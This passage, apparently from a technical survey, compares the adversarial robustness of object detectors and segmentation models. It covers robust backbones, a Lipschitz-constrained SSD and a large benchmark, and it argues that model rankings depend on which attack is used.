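The robust backbone raised the clean score by 11 points and every attacked score by 11 to 13. The choice of training loss mattered far less. Zhang and Wang's method and a class-weighted alternative are both more complex than attacking the plain detection loss during training, but they scored within about 1.5 points of that simpler approach under every attack.

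Most of the robustness seems to come directly from the ImageNet training. With the backbone's weights frozen, Faster R-CNN still reached 30.0% under the class-loss attack. With the same optimiser and a full learning rate for the backbone, it reached only 21.2%, presumably because training the detector overwrote the robust features. Unlike in segmentation, longer training did not let the ordinary backbone catch up.

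Li and colleagues conclude that backbones matter more for robustness than the rest of the detector. On COCO, with a budget of 4/255, replacing ResNet-50 with a robust ConvNeXt-T raised AP under the class-loss attack by 4 to 7 points on three detectors. When all three used ResNet-50, they differed by at most 2.5 points. Under the combined attack, however, they differed by up to 5.3 points, which is about as much as changing the backbone raised AP, so the conclusion depends partly on the attack.

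### When the attack decides the winner

A 2026 experiment shows this dependence within a single detector family. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, limit how strongly an SSD can react to any change in its input. A function $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\Lambda$ if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le \Lambda\, \|\delta\|_2$$

The whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so the layers are constrained one at a time. But the layers that predict box coordinates are left unconstrained, so the detector has no guarantee.

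They then gave a standard SSD and a Lipschitz SSD the same adversarial training, using Zhang and Wang's method. The test budget was 5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 image, that is about 2.5/255 per colour value. The scores are mAP in percent on PASCAL VOC, at an overlap threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | Standard SSD | Lipschitz SSD |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| class loss | 16.8 | 13.2 |
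| box loss | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| TOG, fabrication | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| TOG, vanishing | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| TOG, mislabelling | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The standard SSD does better against the two losses that both models saw in training, and the Lipschitz SSD does better against the other four attacks. Lébé and colleagues conclude that their constraint helps against unseen attacks. But an attacker with full access would choose the most damaging attack for each model. DAG reduces the standard SSD to 15.1% and the class loss reduces the Lipschitz SSD to 13.2%, so the standard SSD is slightly more robust by this measure. The constraint's largest gain, 15 points, is against mislabelling, the weakest of the six attacks on both models.

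Patches can also expose weaknesses in adversarially trained detectors. In *AdROD* (2026), a detector trained on attacks against people performed noticeably worse under semi-transparent attacks on stop signs than another adversarially trained detector.

### Ranking 137 models at once

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tests far more models than any of these papers. It runs 6,139 evaluations, 2,052 on 76 segmentation models and 4,087 on 61 detectors. These include ordinary image corruptions such as fog, blur and noise as well as attacks. Each model's reliability score is its lowest mIoU or mAP under a small set of attacks, usually run for 20 iterations. For segmentation, the attacks are PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD.

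At 8/255, almost all the segmentation models fail completely, leaving too little variation to study what makes one more robust than another. This is unsurprising because researchers have mostly optimised these models for clean images. When Croce and colleagues ran SEA on an ordinarily trained UPerNet, even a budget of 1/255 left only 4.9% of pixels correct. The benchmark broadens this evidence to many architectures, and none of the usual design choices provides robustness as a side effect. For example, transformer backbones cope better with corruptions, but resistance to corruptions does not reliably predict resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

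For detectors, the reliability score uses only PGD and BIM, which is essentially PGD without a random start. The paper argues that general attacks make the comparison fair because they work on every architecture without adaptation, and that its aim is to compare models rather than measure their absolute robustness. It also considers 20 iterations enough for relative results.

The second argument requires that a stronger or different attack would leave the order of the models unchanged. The COCO results of Li and colleagues provide a test. All three detectors have the same robust ResNet-50 backbone, and all three attacks are 20-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. The scores are AP at an overlap threshold of 0.5:

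| Detector | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | Both, class-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | **29.3** |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | **44.4** | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | **27.7** | 43.8 | 27.4 |

A different detector ranks first under each attack, although the attacks differ only in their loss. Rankings can also reverse with the number of iterations. DDC-AT outperformed plain adversarial training after 20 iterations of PGD but did worse after 40.

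Larger differences are more stable across attacks. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the robust ConvNeXt-T improved all three detectors under all three attacks. The defence therefore holds for broad comparisons, such as between robust and ordinary backbones, but not for detectors whose scores are only a few points apart.

Even a clear lead may mean little if the attack is too weak for the models being tested. The benchmark lists DINO with a large backbone among the models that combine good clean accuracy with good reliability. But the vanishing version of AFOG, the attack that learns where to perturb, reduced DINO with a large Swin-L backbone to 2.4% mAP after ten iterations at 8/255.
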